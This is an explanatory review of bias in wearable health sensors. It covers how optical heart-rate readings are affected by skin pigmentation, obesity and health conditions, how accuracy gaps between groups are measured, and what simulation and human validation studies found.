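# Bias in wearable health sensing: how body characteristics and health conditions make accuracy unequal

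## How wearables infer health, and how unequal accuracy is measured

Wearable health devices are watches, rings, patches and clips that record signals from the body and use them to assess health. The first commercial wrist-worn pulse sensor appeared in 2012, according to *The Representation of Different Populations in Studies*, a scoping review from 2026. Its makers built it for athletes who wanted to train without a chest strap. Consumer devices now also report blood oxygen, breathing rate, blood pressure, and scores for sleep and stress. Most of these are estimates that software infers from recordings of light, movement or voltage, and their accuracy can vary from one body to another. Bias here means that the errors are related to a bodily characteristic or an illness, so that one group of people gets worse readings than everyone else.

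### One reading, from sensor to screen

A smartwatch measures heart rate with light. A green light-emitting diode (LED) on the underside of the watch shines into the skin, and a detector beside it records, many times a second, how much light comes back. This signal contains the pulse, but also the effects of breathing, arm movement and daylight leaking under the strap, so software filters it. *Determinants of photoplethysmography signal quality at the wrist* (Charlton, Marozas and colleagues, 2025), which used recordings from 1,142 people, kept only variations between 0.5 and 8 cycles per second to find the beats. The lower limit corresponds to 30 beats per minute, and anything slower is unlikely to be a heartbeat. An algorithm then marked each pulse wave. If the waves come 0.8 seconds apart, the heart rate is 60 ÷ 0.8, or 75 beats per minute.

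Software often also has to decide whether a segment of signal is usable. One common check averages all the pulse waves in the segment into a template and computes how closely each wave correlates with it. The correlations are near 1 in a clean segment. They are lower if the wearer was, for example, chopping vegetables, and the software can then discard the segment.

A wearable can measure heart rate with little more than counting beats, but it needs a model to infer a sleep stage or give a blood pressure warning. *Human-centred artificial intelligence for mobile health sensing* (Dang, Spathis and colleagues, 2023) describes a sequence that nearly all such systems share. Software cleans the data, cuts it into segments, often with a window that slides along the recording, and then extracts features. Engineers may design these features by hand (the interval between beats or the height of a wave,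 for example), or a neural network may learn them from the data. A model turns the features into an output, which can be a number, a category such as "deep sleep", or a probability that the software compares with a threshold to decide whether to send an alert.

Researchers cannot see most of the processing that turns a wearable's signals into health measurements. *Wearable technologies for health research* points out that developers make many fairly subjective decisions before a researcher receives any numbers, even though people often call wearable data "objective". These decisions can also change during a study. While Mulholland, MacDonald and colleagues (2025) were testing three heart rate monitors for *Influence of skin pigmentation on the accuracy and data quality*, Garmin updated its watch's software three times and SlateSafety updated its armband's twice. The researchers could not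 decline the updates or see the raw signal or the algorithms.

### Light, movement and voltage

Photoplethysmography (PPG) measures the pulse by shining light into the skin and recording how much returns. Arterial blood absorbs light, so each heartbeat dims the returning light slightly. The signal has a large steady part, which depends on skin pigment, muscle, veins and bone, and a small pulsing part, which comes from the arteries. The perfusion index expresses the pulsing part as a percentage of the steady part. It was typically between 0.1% and 0.8% in the recordings of Charlton and colleagues, so small disturbances matter. The median signal-to-noise ratio was 18.6 decibels when the wearer was lying down and 9.0 when the wearer was standing with the arm hanging, a roughly ninefold loss in the ratio of signal power to noise power. How good the signal has to be depends on its use. Heart rate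 depends on the timing of the waves and may still be measurable from a noisy signal. Blood pressure estimates use the detailed shape of each wave and probably need a much cleaner signal. Blood oxygen estimates compare how strongly the signal pulses at different colours of light. *The 2023 wearable photoplethysmography roadmap* (Charlton, Allen and colleagues, 2023) notes that researchers still disagree about where in the tissue the signal originates.

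Inertial sensors record movement. An accelerometer measures acceleration, including gravity, along three axes, and some devices add a gyroscope to measure rotation. Step-counting software searches the trace for a regular rhythm, and sleep software relies heavily on stillness. The sensor records a stiff gait as accurately as a supple one, and errors tend to arise later, in the model that interprets the trace. *Privacy, ethics, transparency, and accountability in AI systems for wearable devices* (Radanliev, 2025) describes how developers validate such models on public datasets in which volunteers perform labelled activities. A model built that way fits the movements of those volunteers. Someone who shuffles, or who pushes a walking frame and so barely swings their arms, produces a different trace for the same number of steps.

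An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity as small voltage differences between electrodes on the skin. Each beat produces a sharp spike, which makes its timing easy to find, and the shape of the trace shows how the electrical impulse travels through the heart. Chest straps and adhesive patches can record continuously, but a watch usually needs the wearer to touch it with the other hand to complete the circuit, so it records only for short periods on request. An ECG does not use light, so melanin (the pigment in skin) does not interfere with it, though movement and poor contact still do. Researchers often use an ECG, or a chest strap that detects the same signal, as the reference measurement against which they judge an optical device.

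### The attributes that matter to a sensor

Fairness research in machine learning has mostly compared groups by age, sex and race. In *(Un)fair devices*, Yfantidou, Constantinides and colleagues (2026) argue that developers of personal devices should look beyond legally protected attributes to height, weight and health conditions. A physiology-based attribute is a bodily characteristic that can affect a signal, such as weight, height, body fat or skin tone. A health-condition attribute is a diagnosis or disability that can affect a signal or its meaning, such as diabetes, hypertension, sleep apnoea (repeated pauses in breathing during sleep) or Parkinson's disease. *Uncovering Bias in Personal Informatics* (2023) audited data from MyHeart Counts, a smartphone-based heart study, and found that bias was greatest against female users and users with diabetes, joint problems or hypertension. An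 audit by age, sex and race alone would have missed the bias linked to those three health conditions.

Demographic categories often stand in for these attributes because hospitals and companies already have them on file, but they are poor substitutes. In *Performance of pulse oximeters as a function of race* (Marlar, Knabe and colleagues, 2024), research staff graded the skin colour of 579 hospital patients on an 11-point scale by comparing it with pictures of hands. Patients who identified as Black scored from 1 to 9, with a median of 6, and patients who identified as White scored from 1 to 6. Some White patients were therefore as dark as the typical Black patient, and some Black patients were among the palest in the study. The sample included only 33 Black patients, so the exact range is uncertain. But if melanin causes an error, sorting people by race when the groups overlap this much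 puts affected and unaffected people in both groups and will usually understate the effect.

In the wrist recordings, the signal-to-noise ratio rose by about 1.2 decibels per decade of age. Charlton and colleagues think this is probably because older hearts beat more regularly and pulse waves lose their secondary bumps as people age. Both changes raise the ratio without making the measurement more accurate, so the rise doesn't show that PPG works better in older people.

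Attributes are also often correlated. *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* (Petersen, Holm and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model that performs poorly in elderly people and is tested on a sample where a higher proportion of women than men are elderly. The results are then worse for women than for men, although age is the cause. The same could easily happen with weight and hypertension, or with skin tone and the kind of clinic where researchers recruited participants. To separate such effects, a study has to record both attributes for each person and include enough people with each combination.

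Even a physiology-based attribute may only roughly summarise the body properties that affect a light or motion sensor. For example, a higher body mass index (BMI, weight in kilograms divided by height in metres squared) is associated with changes in skin thickness and in the density and depth of small blood vessels, and these changes alter the path of the light. The measured effect of BMI was small and inconsistent across the study's 1,142 participants, who came from two sets recorded under different protocols. In one set, higher BMI was associated with a slightly worse signal-to-noise ratio but, oddly, a slightly better template match; in the other, it was associated with neither. Diabetes showed no significant association with any quality measure, and the results for skin tone were mixed. Only six people had the darkest skin type on the six-type Fitzpatrick scale, which classifies skin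 by how it burns and tans, so the study provides little evidence about people with very dark skin.

### Three routes from attribute to error

Petersen and colleagues use a standard result from statistics to separate the causes of poor performance in a group. Imagine training the same kind of model many times, each time on a fresh sample of people. For any one group, the expected squared error splits into a sum:

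expected squared error = systematic miss² + instability + irreducible error

The systematic miss is the difference between the model's average prediction and the best prediction anyone could make from the same inputs. Instability is how much the prediction varies from one training sample to the next. For a group, the squared systematic miss and the instability are averaged over its members. Irreducible error is the error that even the best possible model would make, because the inputs do not contain enough information. An attribute can affect any of these three terms, and the remedy depends on which one it affects.

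A weaker or noisier signal raises the irreducible error. Yfantidou and colleagues review research on cuffless blood pressure sensing in which signal quality was lower in overweight people because more tissue lies over the artery at the wrist. More training data from overweight people cannot restore information the sensor never captured. The clearest demonstration comes from chest X-rays, where a model trained only on images from women still did worse at finding some lung conditions, including collapsed lung, in women than in men. This may well be because breast tissue partly obscures the image. When a poor signal causes the error, the useful remedies are a better sensor or an additional one.

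In other cases the signal is clear but means different things in different people. Beta blockers, which many people take for heart disease, slow the heart. A heart rate of 110 might mean a gentle walk for one person and hard effort for someone on the drug. A model that receives the heart rate but no information about the drug must give both people the same answer, and training will usually pull that answer towards the larger group. Stiff arteries cause a similar problem for blood pressure estimates in people with hypertension. The remedy is to give the model the missing information or to fit a separate model for the group, although a separate model has fewer people to learn from.

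Illness sometimes makes the task easier. In one contactless, radar-based sleep monitor, frequent apnoea disturbed the signal in ways that helped the model tell sleep stages apart, and the model made more errors for people with mild apnoea.

Accuracy can also be unequal because some groups are scarce in the training data. Standard training minimises the average error over everyone in the dataset. With 900 people in one group and 100 in another, training favours a change that improves predictions by 1 beat per minute for the larger group even if it worsens them by 8 for the smaller, because 900 × 1 is more than 100 × 8. Scarcity also makes the model unstable for the smaller group. Fall detectors are a common example, because developers train them on young people pretending to fall and sell them for use by the elderly. This is the cause of unequal accuracy that collecting more data can remove.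 It is probably common, since surveys find that participants in device research are mostly young and, in studies that recorded race, mostly White.

Petersen and colleagues give good reasons to think that some gaps in accuracy have causes other than a shortage of data. When they trained models to detect Alzheimer's disease from brain scans, raising the share of women in a training set of fixed size slightly improved results for both women and men, which would not be expected if accuracy depended only on how well each group was represented. Most of their evidence comes from medical imaging, so applying it to watches relies more on the shared mathematics than on direct tests. They suggest adding people from the group with the higher error to the training data in steps and measuring the error each time. If it keeps falling, more data will help, but if it levels off well above the other group's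 error, the problem is probably in the signal or in information the model lacks. This check doesn't work if the reference measurement is itself wrong more often in one group.

### Measuring the error

For a number such as heart rate, every measure of accuracy starts from the difference between the device value and the reference value. The mean signed error is the average of these differences and shows whether a device reads high or low overall. Opposite errors cancel, so a device that reads 10 beats per minute too high half the time and 10 too low the other half has a mean signed error of zero. Many papers call this average "bias", which is easy to confuse with unequal performance between groups. The sign also needs checking. Marlar and colleagues, for instance, subtract the device value from the reference value, so a negative error means the device read too high.

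The mean absolute error is the average size of the difference, ignoring its direction. In the example just given, it is 10. Limits of agreement describe the spread of the errors and are calculated as the mean signed error plus and minus 1.96 standard deviations of the differences. If the errors follow a roughly bell-shaped distribution, about 95% of them fall within these limits. For the SlateSafety armband, Mulholland and colleagues found a mean signed error of 0.7 beats per minute and a standard deviation of 3.7, giving limits of about −6.5 and 8.0. The Apple Watch in the same test had limits of −2.2 and 2.1. Both devices look excellent on mean signed error alone, but the armband's limits are more than three times as far apart. Both sets of figures come from 30-second averages, in which briefer errors could cancel out.

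For a yes-or-no output, such as a warning of an irregular heartbeat, researchers measure accuracy with sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the model flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the model does not flag. Lowering the alert threshold raises sensitivity but usually lowers specificity, so each figure means little without the other. The probability that a particular alert is right, called the positive predictive value, depends on both figures and on how common the condition is.

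An accuracy gap is the difference in a model's error between two groups, and it needs the error measure stated alongside it. Suppose a watch has a mean absolute error of 3 beats per minute in 900 people and 9 in another 100. The overall error is

(900 × 3 + 100 × 9) ÷ 1,000 = 3.6

The overall average error of 3.6 beats per minute doesn't show the gap of 6 between the two groups. A US standard for heart monitors allows readings to differ from the reference by up to 10% or 5 beats per minute, whichever is greater, which is 7.5 at a true heart rate of 75. The overall error is within that limit, but the smaller group's average error exceeds it. A new software version could even improve the overall error to 3.0 while raising the smaller group's error to 12, if it cut the larger group's to 2.

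Discarded segments make an average error even more misleading, because the average covers only the readings that are kept. If the 100 people in the example lose half their readings to quality checks, and the average is taken over readings instead of people, the overall error drops from 3.6 to about 3.3 even though nobody's watch has become more accurate. Some people are likely to lose more readings than others. Charlton and colleagues show a clean recording that scored badly on signal-to-noise ratio only because the heartbeat was irregular. A quality check that relied on such a score could discard readings from the people an irregular-heartbeat detector is meant to identify.

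In the exercise test of heart rate monitors, 10 of the 28 participants (36%) had dark skin, measured directly with a colorimeter, and they accounted for 85% of the armband's missing data. The armband lost 20% of its readings overall. Everyone followed the same 55-minute protocol, so these shares imply that it lost nearly half the readings from darker-skinned participants and about one in twenty from the others. The same 10 people accounted for half of the Apple Watch's unexplained losses, though those were only about 2% of its data, and their share of the Garmin's was no higher than their share of the participants. Mulholland and colleagues then removed extreme errors before the analysis, and 56% to 62% of those, depending on the device, also came from these 10 people. Among the remaining readings, skin colour made no detectable difference to the error of either watch and a difference of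 about 1 beat per minute for the armband. With only 10 people in the group, one or two bad recordings could change the missing-data figures considerably. Still, a report of near-equal error is much more informative if it also gives the percentage of each group's readings that the device captured.

### Unequal accuracy and unequal outputs

A device can give two groups different results and be accurate for both. If people with severe arthritis walk 3,000 steps a day and their neighbours walk 8,000, an accurate step counter shows 3,000 and 8,000. Some fairness measures use only the outputs. Demographic parity requires the outputs to have the same distribution in every group, and the disparate impact ratio divides one group's rate of favourable outputs by another's. These measures make sense where the groups ought to receive the same thing, but they would rate an accurate step counter as unfair.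 For most health measurements, a more relevant measure is the accuracy gap, which is the difference between groups in how closely the outputs match each person's true value.

Accuracy gaps also need careful interpretation. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) shows that even the best possible model will generally have different error rates in groups whose health differs. Suppose a model sorts people into two bands and flags everyone in the higher one. In both groups, 60% of people in the higher band have the condition, as do 10% in the lower band. If the groups differ only in the share of people in each band, their error rates will still differ.

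| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People in the 60% band (flagged) | 500 | 100 |
| People in the 10% band (not flagged) | 500 | 900 |
| People with the condition | 350 | 150 |
| Flagged among those with the condition | 300 | 60 |
| Sensitivity | 86% | 40% |
| Specificity | 69% | 95% |

The risk estimates are equally correct in both groups, but the model misses 14% of the cases in Group A and 60% in Group B. Pfohl and colleagues conclude that a difference in sensitivity is not by itself evidence of a faulty model, and they recommend also comparing groups after weighting them to have a similar mix of people. This is sound advice for finding the cause of the difference, but the 90 people in Group B whom the model missed may still have taken the absence of an alert as good news.

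How to respond to unequal accuracy depends partly on values. When the task is harder in one group, forcing the error rates to be equal usually makes the model worse for the other group. Petersen and colleagues call this "leveling down" and consider it especially undesirable in medicine. They would rather improve the results of the worse-served group, even where that means measuring something new about the people in it.

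## Optical heart rate, skin tone and obesity

Melanin and obesity can both weaken the signal in watches that measure heart rate with green light. Melanin absorbs the light, and obesity is associated with thicker skin that carries less blood. A watch can still measure heart rate correctly from a weak signal, and some of the disagreement about these devices comes from treating signal loss as proof of error. In laboratory tests, mass-market watches have mostly shown small or undetectable differences in accuracy by skin tone and body size, but the tests were short and included few people with very dark skin.

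### How melanin and thicker skin weaken the pulse

Melanin lies in the epidermis, the outer layer of the skin, which is about 0.1 mm thick. The blood vessels lie below it, so light from a watch crosses the pigment twice, on the way in and out. Melanin absorbs less light as the wavelength increases, so it absorbs more green light than red, and more red than infrared. Watches still use green light, at around 530 nanometres (nm), because it can give a more accurate heart rate than red light when the wearer is moving, as *The Importance of Data Quality Control in Using Fitbit Device Data* explains.

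Setchfield, Gorman and colleagues (2024), in *Effect of skin color on optical properties*, pooled published measurements of how skin absorbs and scatters light. Dark skin absorbed 6% to 74% more than light skin, depending on the wavelength. Averaged across visible and near-infrared light, the first 0.1 mm of skin removed 14% to 18% of the light, and 90% to 97% of the remainder was gone by a depth of 1.93 mm. Most of the light is therefore lost below the pigment, whatever the skin tone, although melanin absorbs a larger share of green light than this average suggests.

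There are very few of these measurements for dark skin. The pooled data on Fitzpatrick types V and VI came from three papers with 12 people in total. Green-light data are even scarcer. One of the three papers has none for these types because the skin absorbed too much light for the method to work. Another measured newborn babies, and the third included only one person of type VI.

To a first approximation, melanin dims the steady light and the pulse signal by the same proportion. Suppose the detector receives 1,000 units of steady light and a pulse of 4 units, a perfusion index of 0.4%. A darker epidermis that let half as much light through would cut these to 500 and 2. The perfusion index would still be 0.4%, but the pulse would be closer in size to the sensor's electronic noise and to any daylight leaking under the strap.

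Obesity affects the signal differently from melanin. The dermis, the layer that contains the skin's blood vessels, is thicker and has fewer capillaries, so more of the returning light has passed through tissue that doesn't pulse. The detector might still receive 1,000 units of steady light but a pulse of 2 units instead of 4, which halves the perfusion index (the ratio of pulsing to steady light). The difference is less clear in real skin, because light scatters along many routes and melanin also lowers the perfusion index somewhat.

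### When a weaker pulse becomes a wrong heart rate

A smaller pulse does not change the timing of the waves, so software that can still detect them will report the same heart rate.

Even a severe loss of signal need not cause a heart rate error by itself. Cutting the pulse signal by 61%, the largest loss in any of the wrist simulations described below, would lower the signal-to-noise ratio by about 8 decibels if the noise stayed constant. Standing up lowered the ratio by 9.6 decibels in the wrist recordings of Charlton and colleagues, yet watches can usually still read the heart rate of someone standing still.

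Errors start when another part of the signal is as large as the pulse. Movement shifts the sensor against the skin and disturbs the blood flow beneath it, often in a regular rhythm. Walking at 110 steps per minute, for example, adds a wave that repeats 110 times per minute. If the true heart rate is 95 and the heartbeat's wave is weaker, the software may track the steps instead and display 110.

Bent, Goldstein and colleagues (2020) call this "signal crossover" in *Investigating sources of inaccuracy in wearable optical heart rate sensors*. Walking significantly increased the error in all six devices they tested except the Apple Watch. The error during typing was often nearly as large as during walking, although typing moves the wrist very little.

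A person with a weak pulse signal may therefore get readings as good as anyone else's while sitting but very poor ones while walking, or none if the software discards that data. This means an accuracy gap is more likely to show up in large errors and missing readings during movement than in the average error at rest.

### What the simulations assumed

The claim that obesity weakens the signal far more than pigment does comes mainly from two modelling studies at Florida International University. Both used Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer models the random scattering and absorption of many photons in virtual tissue and counts those that reach the detector. The probabilities of each are based on measured properties of skin, fat and blood.

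In *Synthetic photoplethysmography (PPG) of the radial artery through parallelized Monte Carlo*, Boonya-ananta, Rodriguez and colleagues (2021) built a virtual wrist with an epidermis, a dermis and a layer of fat containing the radial artery. They widened the artery as a pressure wave passed along it and calculated the returning light at 89 positions of the wave. To represent obesity, they began by changing four tissue properties one at a time.

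| Assumed change as BMI rises from 25 to 45 | Fall in the pulsing share of the light |
|---|---|
| Dermis thickens from 1.0 to 2.5 mm | 41.4% |
| Artery lies at 3.5 mm instead of 2.5 mm | 32.1% |
| Dermis contains 40% less blood | 18.0% |
| Dermis dries out (water loss set at 60%) | 14.0% |

Combining the thicker dermis with a deeper artery reduced the pulsing share from 8.1% to 4.66%, a 43% drop. In a virtual wrist without obesity, raising melanin from 3% to 42% of the epidermis reduced the pulsing share by 17.1%.

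Dermal thickness has the largest effect but is a fairly uncertain assumption. Its range came from a study of skin thickness in people with diabetes, and the model gives everyone of the same BMI the same skin. The shape of the simulated wave was compared with recordings from a few healthy volunteers, but the predicted loss was not checked against recordings from people with obesity.

The model also differs from a smartwatch in that it represents a clinical sensor, which shines red and infrared light at the radial artery on the palm side of the wrist, with the detector almost a centimetre from the light source. A watch shines green light into the back of the wrist, where it mainly reaches small vessels in the skin, and the model leaves out the pulsing of those vessels. The model's starting perfusion index of 8.1% is at least ten times what Charlton and colleagues typically recorded. The simulated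 waveforms used red light, which melanin absorbs much less than green, so the comparison probably understates how much pigment affects a watch.

*Monte Carlo analysis of optical heart rate sensors in commercial wearables* (Ajmal et al., 2021) simulated an Apple Watch Series 5, a Fitbit Versa 2 and a Polar M600 on wearers with BMIs from 20 to 45 and all six Fitzpatrick skin types. The largest loss of signal was 61.2% in the Fitbit, 32.9% in the Polar and 32% in the Apple Watch. These figures are for the closest light source and detector in each device.

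Ajmal and colleagues attribute the 61.2% signal loss in the Fitbit to higher BMI and darker skin together. Later papers from the same university present these results as separate losses for obesity and skin tone. For example, *Body fat, skin tone, and the accuracy of smartwatch caloric expenditure estimates* (Kostrna, Oparina and colleagues, 2026) gives a loss of up to 60% for severe obesity and 15% for increased melanin. If melanin alone removes 15% of the signal and the two effects multiply, obesity alone would remove about 54%, because 0.85 × 0.46 is about 0.39, the share of the signal left. Obesity still has the larger effect in the Fitbit, but 60% overstates it. In the other two watches, the combined loss was only about half as large.

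Simulations of pigment alone disagree even more. *Monte Carlo simulation of the effect of melanin concentration on light-tissue interactions* (Al-Halawani, Qassem and Kyriacou, 2024) modelled a finger in red light at 660 nm and found that the pulsing share was more than six times as large in light skin as in dark skin. *Analysis of the Effect of Skin Pigmentation and Oxygen Saturation* (2025), by the same three researchers, found that the light returning at the peak of the pulse fell by only 3% to 4% at this wavelength as pigmentation increased. The two papers measured different quantities, so they do not strictly contradict each other, but it would be unwise to treat any of these figures as the loss a real wearer would experience.

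### What happened when people wore the devices

Bent and colleagues, unusually, recruited roughly equal numbers of people from each Fitzpatrick type. Fifty-three adults with a mean age of about 26 wore six devices while sitting, breathing deeply, walking on a treadmill and typing, with an ECG patch as the reference. At rest, the mean absolute error was highest in the darkest group (type VI, 10.6 beats per minute) and lowest in the second darkest (type V, 8.6). During walking, it was highest in type IV (14.8) and lowest in type III (10.1). The statistical model found no overall effect of skin tone, and the pattern of errors isn't what one would expect if pigment were the main cause.

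Device choice mattered far more. At rest, the mean absolute error ranged from 4.4 beats per minute for the Apple Watch 4 to 16.5 for the Biovotion Everion, an armband sold to researchers. Walking barely changed the Apple Watch's error (4.6) but raised the Biovotion's to 19.8. More expensive and more recent devices were generally more accurate, although with only six devices the team could not separate the effects of price and age.

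The influence of skin tone differed significantly between devices, which complicates the finding of no effect. Bent and colleagues traced the difference to the Biovotion, an armband. They also found no difference in missing data between skin types, but they had to leave out the Biovotion, the one device that showed a skin-tone effect, because it fills gaps in its own readings. In the exercise test by Mulholland and colleagues, the device that lost nearly half its readings from darker-skinned participants was also an armband. This may be a coincidence. Both are specialist products, and their software could be responsible as easily as their position on the arm.

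The errors in the 2020 test were also surprisingly large for people sitting still, averaging 9.5 beats per minute. With errors that size, a skin-tone gap of 1 or 2 beats would have been hard to detect. The devices' readings sometimes lagged the ECG by up to 43 seconds, for reasons the team could not establish, but realigning the signals did not change the conclusions.

In *Response To*, a critique published in the same journal, Colvonen (2021) warned against taking the result as reassurance. Colvonen argued that the study had too few people with the darkest skin (nine by Colvonen's count, ten by the study's) to detect an effect that might depend on arm hair, sweat, body mass or activity as well as pigment. Colvonen also objected to the Fitzpatrick scale because type VI covers a wide range of skin colours, and suggested that sensors may fail in only some of the people within it.

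In *Reply*, Bent, Enache and colleagues (2021) responded that they had planned the sample size in advance and that errors varied no more in the groups with darker skin than in those with lighter skin. This tests Colvonen's idea, because errors should be more scattered in a group where the sensor fails for some people. With ten people, though, the test would detect only a large difference in scatter. Bent and colleagues also reported that weight, BMI and body fat had no relationship with accuracy and did not change the effect of skin tone.

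Colvonen was right about the sample size, and the problem is worse than the critique suggests. The team calculated that 48 people, eight per skin type, would give an 80% chance of detecting a medium-sized difference (a Cohen's f of 0.3). Both the paper and the reply give the significance threshold as 0.5, where researchers normally use 0.05. This looks like a misprint, but 48 people are enough only if the threshold is 0.5. At 0.05, comparing six groups would take about 150 people to detect a difference of that size, and 48 people would have about a one in four chance of detecting it. The study is reasonable evidence against a very large skin-tone effect in these devices, but weak evidence against a moderate one.

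### The newer tests

The best recent data on body size come from *PPG-Based Heart Rate Accuracy in Hispanic Adults with Fitzpatrick III–V Skin Tones* (Kostrna, Oparina and colleagues, 2026). Fifty-eight adults cycled while wearing an Apple Watch Series 8, a Garmin Forerunner 955, a Samsung Galaxy Watch 5 and a Fitbit Sense 2, with a chest strap for comparison. Twenty-five of them had a BMI of 30 or more, averaging 37. The mean absolute error was 2.5 beats per minute for the Apple Watch, 2.9 for the Garmin, 3.4 for the Samsung and 3.9 for the Fitbit, all within the usual industry tolerance.

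Mean absolute error did not detectably differ between people with a BMI below 25 and those with a BMI above 30. Mean signed error did differ, and it rose with body fat (a correlation of 0.30, which accounts for about 9% of the variation). Both results can hold because errors can differ in direction without differing in average size. Agreement with the chest strap was also somewhat lower in people with more body fat.

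The gap may be smaller than the simulations suggest because participants sat on a recumbent bicycle and held its side handles, which kept their arms still. A weak pulse should matter most when the arms are moving. The percentage error fell slightly as heart rate rose, which fits the idea that movement causes more error than effort does. A test of people with severe obesity doing housework or walking briskly would be more informative.

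The average error was 2.9% of the true heart rate for skin type III, 2.7% for type IV and 4.5% for type V. After adjusting for BMI and repeated measurements of the same person, the error for type V was about 1.6 percentage points higher than for the other two types, or roughly 2 beats per minute at a heart rate of 130. This result was of borderline statistical significance and is based on four people. Kostrna and colleagues also looked for combined effects of skin tone, body fat and exercise intensity, and found that the direction of these effects differed between brands. They rightly treat those results as ideas for larger studies.

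Mulholland and colleagues reported near-equal errors after excluding extreme errors, more than half of which came from their darker-skinned participants. Together with the other tests, this suggests that pigment has little effect on a typical reading from a current mainstream watch but may make occasional extreme errors more common. The evidence on extreme errors comes from only ten people with dark skin.

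Better devices may explain some of the conflict with earlier research. *The Importance of Data Quality Control in Using Fitbit Device Data* contrasts the null result from 2020 with a test by Shcherbina and colleagues, who used watches from 2014 to 2016 and found larger heart rate errors in people with darker skin. The participants and methods also differed, so the comparison cannot show that newer sensors solved the problem.

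Some secondary accounts report much larger skin-tone differences than the experiments they cite. Asif, AlSaafeen and colleagues (2025) write in *Photoplethysmography in Diverse Skin Tones* that Bent and colleagues found an error of more than 20% in darker-skinned people during cycling and resistance exercise. But the participants in Bent's study did neither activity, and the study found no overall effect of skin tone. The review also contradicts itself about a test of seven smartwatches. Its text reports that some read 10 to 15 beats too low in darker-skinned people, while its table reports similar accuracy across skin tones but less data from darker-skinned users.

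In NC State's 2023 press release *How a Failure to Understand Race Leads to Flawed Health Tech*, the researchers Beza Merid and Vanessa Volpe say that optical sensors are less accurate for people with darker skin, and argue that excluding these people from development and testing is itself a form of racial bias. Their study examined existing research, device manuals and a lawsuit, but did not measure accuracy. The argument about exclusion holds even if the average error is small, because a company that has not tested its sensor on dark skin has no basis for claiming that it works on it.

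### Measuring skin tone

The dermatologist Thomas Fitzpatrick developed the Fitzpatrick scale in 1975 to help choose doses of ultraviolet light for treating skin disease. The two darkest skin types were added later. The scale does not measure melanin, and Setchfield and colleagues note that it is unreliable for darker skin.

Researchers also apply the scale in different ways, so "type V" may not mean quite the same thing in any two of these studies. Bent and colleagues had one person hold a printed colour palette against each participant's wrist and choose the closest match. Kostrna and colleagues used the participants' own descriptions of their skin. *Validity of heart rate measurements in wrist-based monitors across skin tones* (Hung, Serwa and colleagues, 2025) tested a Fitbit Charge 5 at rest and during cycling and merged the six types into three groups, with types V and VI forming one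 "darker" category. Merging makes each group larger, but it also makes an error confined to the darkest skin harder to see.

Other visual scales have more categories, such as the von Luschan scale, which has 36 shades. Bent and colleagues used it alongside the Fitzpatrick palette, and the two gave almost identical rankings, with a correlation of 0.98. But the same person made both matches in the same room, so the correlation is better evidence of that person's consistency than of whether either scale tracks melanin.

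The Monk Skin Tone Scale, which the sociologist Ellis Monk developed and Google released in 2022, has ten shades, with more dark shades than Fitzpatrick's six types. It records how skin looks, which is closer to what matters for an optical sensor than the reaction to sun that Fitzpatrick's types describe. Ratings still depend on the observer's eye, the lighting and the quality of the printed or displayed colours. None of the heart rate tests described above used the Monk scale.

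Colorimetry replaces the eye with an instrument that shines light on the skin and measures what returns. Researchers often convert the result into the individual typology angle (ITA), which Mulholland and colleagues used because it correlates strongly with melanin:

ITA = arctan((L − 50) ÷ b) × 180 ÷ π

L is lightness, from 0 for black to 100 for white, and b runs from blue to yellow. Skin with L = 70 and b = 15 has an angle of about 53°, which counts as light. Skin with L = 35 and the same b has an angle of −45°, which counts as dark. Because the angle is continuous, researchers can test whether the error rises steadily with pigment or only beyond some point, without first sorting people into types.

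Colvonen wanted this kind of measurement to replace visual scales. Bent and colleagues objected that the equipment is expensive and would discourage researchers from recording skin tone at all. The instruments can also be unreliable. Bent and colleagues' handheld spectrophotometer could not distinguish type I skin from type VI, so they left its readings out of the original paper. Kostrna and colleagues' portable colorimeter gave physiologically implausible values, so they used self-report instead. Colorimetry is probably the best available method, but researchers need to check that an instrument can distinguish very light skin from very dark skin before they rely on it.

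Poor classification can hide a real effect. Suppose a watch has a mean absolute error of 8 beats per minute in people with dark skin and 3 in people with light skin, a gap of 5. A study has equal numbers of each, but the person grading skin tone puts 20% of each group in the wrong category. The measured errors are then

"dark" group: 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 3 = 7.0

"light" group: 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 8 = 4.0

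The gap has shrunk from 5 to 3. The required sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the gap, so this study would need nearly three times as many participants to detect a gap of 3 as to detect a gap of 5.

A category that is too broad can also hide an effect, even if everyone is classified correctly. If a sensor adds 6 beats per minute of error for the darkest third of people in type VI and none for the rest, the average error for the whole type rises by only 2. If errors typically vary by about 5 beats per minute from person to person, the average from a study of ten people in that type is uncertain by about 1.6, so the study would probably miss the effect. This example illustrates Colvonen's objection, which applies to every test described above that sorted people by Fitzpatrick type.

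### Changing the light and the sensor

The most obvious remedy is to use light that melanin absorbs less. In the 2025 simulation by Al-Halawani and colleagues, pigment reduced the returning light by 3% to 4% at 660 nm (red) but by less than 0.2% at 940 nm (infrared). Setchfield and colleagues likewise found that skin of all types let through the most light beyond 940 nm. However, movement disrupts green-light readings less, so switching to red could reduce the effect of pigment but make exercise readings worse for everyone. Longer wavelengths also don't remove every skin-tone problem, since blood oxygen sensors use red and infrared light and can still be less accurate on dark skin.

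Some devices, such as the Empatica E4, one of the six in the 2020 test, use both green and red light to detect heartbeats. Bent and colleagues found no difference between skin types in how accurately the E4 measured variation in the time between beats. They tested this only at rest and had no green-only version of the device for comparison, so the result doesn't show whether the red light helped.

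A watch can also shine a brighter light. Garmin's support pages, which Bent and colleagues quote, say that the sensor may have to work harder on skin with more melanin, which can use slightly more battery power. In the sunglasses example, doubling the light would fully restore the signal, raising the steady part from 500 to 1,000 units and the pulse from 2 to 4.

Brighter light should help much less with obesity. Doubling it would raise the pulse from 2 units to 4, but it would also double the steady part of the signal. A movement that changes the returning light by 0.3% would then produce a disturbance of 6 units instead of 3, so the pulse would be no easier to pick out. Brightness adjustment could be one reason mainstream watches show so little difference by skin tone when the wearer is still. This is a guess, because all the tests on people used finished products and none compared a watch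 with and without the adjustment.

The arrangement of the lights and detectors may matter as much as their colour. In the simulations by Ajmal and colleagues, the worst signal loss in the Apple Watch was about half that in the Fitbit under the same assumptions about skin. A more distant detector receives less light, but that light has usually travelled deeper, where more of it meets pulsing blood. In the cycling test the Apple Watch also had the lowest error and the Fitbit the highest, but these were later models with different software, so the sensor layout may not be the reason.

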